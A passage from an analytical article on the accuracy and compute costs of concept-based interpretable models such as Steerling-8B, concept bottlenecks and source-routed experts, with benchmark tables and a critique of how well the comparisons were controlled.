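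Guide Labs also used the small diffusion models with concepts to predict that Steerling-8B's loss would be 2.61, but it was 2.72. Closing that gap would take about 1.8 times the compute, even if Steerling-8B improved with compute as fast as the small models did. Steerling-8B used a different mixture of data and a masking schedule that caused problems late in training, so the concepts may not have contributed to the gap.

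The experiment gives good reason to think that the penalty did not grow over a thousandfold range of compute, but it doesn't establish how large the penalty is at eight billion parameters. Measuring that would require a model of the same size trained on the same tokens without the concept module.

### Steerling-8B against other open models

Guide Labs instead compares Steerling-8B with six older open models of about the same size, which by its estimate used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The comparison covers seven tests of common sense, knowledge, science and mathematics. One of them, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems, and separating it from the other six changes the picture:

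| Model | Average of all seven | GSM8K | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B's average is about 11% below the mean of the other six models. It beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek overall only because of GSM8K, and it comes last on the remaining tests. Its GSM8K score was 14.0 after pretraining and rose to 44.4 in mid-training, when about a tenth of the tokens came from a mathematics collection. Its lead over the two older models is therefore better evidence about the effect of mid-training than about the effect of concepts.

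Other differences also put Steerling-8B at a disadvantage. Its pretraining data contained little mathematics or code. Guide Labs attributes a fall in its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, to a masking schedule that hid too much of the text. Changing the schedule and the data in mid-training raised the MMLU score from 29.8 to 46.4. An ordinary model trained with the same data and schedule would presumably have scored lower too.

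The scores may not be comparable across models, since Guide Labs took most of them from the other developers' reports. OLMo 2 scores 79.8 on ARC-Challenge, a science test, while every other model scores between 46 and 53, which suggests that OLMo 2's developers ran the test differently.

On benchmarks, a model with named concepts can score in the range of ordinary models from a few years earlier. These scores can't isolate the effect of assigning concepts, because the models also differ in compute, data and training stages. LLaDA is the closest in kind to Steerling-8B, since both are diffusion models, but they differ in all three respects.

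Guide Labs ran one controlled test of whether training a model to respond to steering makes it worse at other tasks. It trained the pretrained model on 10 billion tokens with and without the steering phases. Scores on five benchmarks changed by −1.6 to +1.4 points, with no consistent direction.

### Vision models and experts

In Koh and colleagues' bird classification experiment, the bottleneck and the standard model were well matched because they used the same convolutional network and photographs. The bottleneck's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher.

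Sinha and colleagues report that ASCENT-ViT classifies images more accurately than other attention-based concept modules on seven vision transformers. This result helps in choosing between concept modules, but it doesn't show how adding one affects accuracy. That would require comparing ASCENT-ViT to the same transformer with an ordinary classifier. Even then, ASCENT-ViT could gain accuracy from its added convolutional network rather than from naming concepts. Training the whole design twice, once with the weight on the attention labels set to zero, would isolate the effect of those labels.

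Assigning concepts to experts mainly increases memory use. In Gururangan and colleagues' model, a labelled text passes through one of eight experts in each layer, so processing it takes about as many operations as in an ordinary transformer, but the model has to store all eight experts. If the residual stream has d numbers, the attention part of a layer has about 4d² weights and a standard feed-forward part has about 8d². With eight experts, the layer's total rises from about 12d² to 68d², or 5.7 times as many.

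An ordinary transformer can therefore match this model in compute or in parameters, but not both. A better comparison would be another mixture of eight experts that uses a learned router to send each token to one expert. Any difference in perplexity would come from how the texts were divided. Measuring how much worse a model performs with an expert switched off doesn't answer this question, because it compares the model with itself.

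### The comparisons side by side

| Model with assigned parts | Compared with | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, 170 million parameters | Transformer, 124 million | Data, steps, size of the inner transformer | Perplexity 20.1 against 20.2; grammar 76.3% against 81.9% |
| Bottleneck text classifier | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Backbone and texts | From 0.6 points worse to 0.3 better |
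| Bottleneck text generator | Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | Backbone and texts | Perplexity of generated text higher on three datasets, lower on one |
| Selective gradient masking | Ordinary model | Parameters, data, steps | 5% to 6% of compute wasted on general knowledge |
| Small models with Steerling's concept module | Same designs without it | Data and, roughly, compute | Gap in loss did not grow with compute |
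| Steerling-8B | Six open models | Parameters, roughly | Average 51.6 against 48.2 to 67.3 |
| Bottleneck bird classifier | Standard network | Backbone and photographs | Error 19.9% against 17.5% |
| Eight experts chosen by source | Ordinary transformer | Operations per token, roughly | 5.7 times as many weights per layer |

Penalties in accuracy or compute were mostly small in the tests with the most closely matched controls, but those tests involved classification or models with well under a billion parameters. The controls are weaker for language models with billions of parameters. Supervising attention heads adds no parameters, and it barely changed perplexity or translation quality in the experiments that measured either.

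### What labels cost

These comparisons leave out the compute needed to produce labels. For Sun and colleagues' classifier, scoring DBpedia took 1.7 hours and training the bottleneck took 9.2 hours, the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Labelling the whole dataset with a language model would have taken about 4,900 hours at the speed they measured. The faster scoring made the method practical, but its scores needed correction.

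Steerling-8B needed far more labels. Guide Labs first built a list of concepts from hundreds of millions of tags, then trained an annotator and ran it on the whole pretraining corpus. The corpus has 11.1 billion chunks, so deciding which of 33,000 concepts each chunk contains takes about 370 trillion yes-or-no judgements. Training the model to respond to steering required another 400 million tokens, each with its own label.

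The matched compute budgets include the model's operations but not the annotator's. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an annotator with a billion parameters would add about 4% to the compute for Steerling-8B. For a model with 100 million parameters, the same annotator would use around three times as much compute as training. Developers can reuse the labels, however, so a company that trains many models on the same text would spend less compute on labelling per model.

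Vision models need fewer but more detailed labels. ASCENT-ViT trains on maps that mark where each concept appears in an image, and a person or another model has to create these maps.

Gradient masking needs only a topic label for each document, which Wikipedia's own classifier supplied in the Wikipedia experiment. But labels can be wrong. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology texts, but it flags more than 8% of the training data, and only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Filtering would discard the harmless flagged text, while selective masking would store what the model learns from it in the reserved slice and lose it at ablation.

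### How an unnamed channel protects accuracy

Sun and colleagues' news generator has four named topics. Suppose its final layer received only the topic, and that a model that ignores the context and guesses tokens by their overall frequency has a perplexity of 1,000. Knowing the topic could divide that by four at most, so the generator's perplexity would be at least 250. The small models that Hewitt and colleagues trained reached about 20.

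An unsupervised channel removes this limit by passing on other information the backbone has computed. The channel can also carry the topic, so the model could predict just as accurately with no weight on the named neurons. Good accuracy in a model with such a channel is therefore poor evidence that its predictions depend much on its named concepts.

Without the adversary, Sun and colleagues' model wrote text with lower perplexity on all four datasets, but its named neurons steered the text much less reliably. Adding the adversary raised perplexity by 2% to 7% on three datasets and nearly doubled it on film reviews. The bottleneck classifier has no unnamed channel, so its accuracy is better evidence that its units contain what the task needs. But it has hundreds of units that can take any value, and concept leakage could supply some of that information.

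In a trial with smaller models, Guide Labs removed the residual, so that every prediction had to come from concepts. The models' abilities suffered enough that Guide Labs kept the residual in Steerling-8B.

Even without the residual, Steerling-8B's predictions would not be fully readable, because after mid-training the model builds each one from up to 128 unnamed concepts as well as up to 32 named ones. Guide Labs also tried increasing the stock of unnamed concepts from three to five times the number of named ones, with no measurable gain. Removing the residual and then reducing the stock step by step would be more informative, because the rise in loss would show how much accuracy depends on unnamed concepts.
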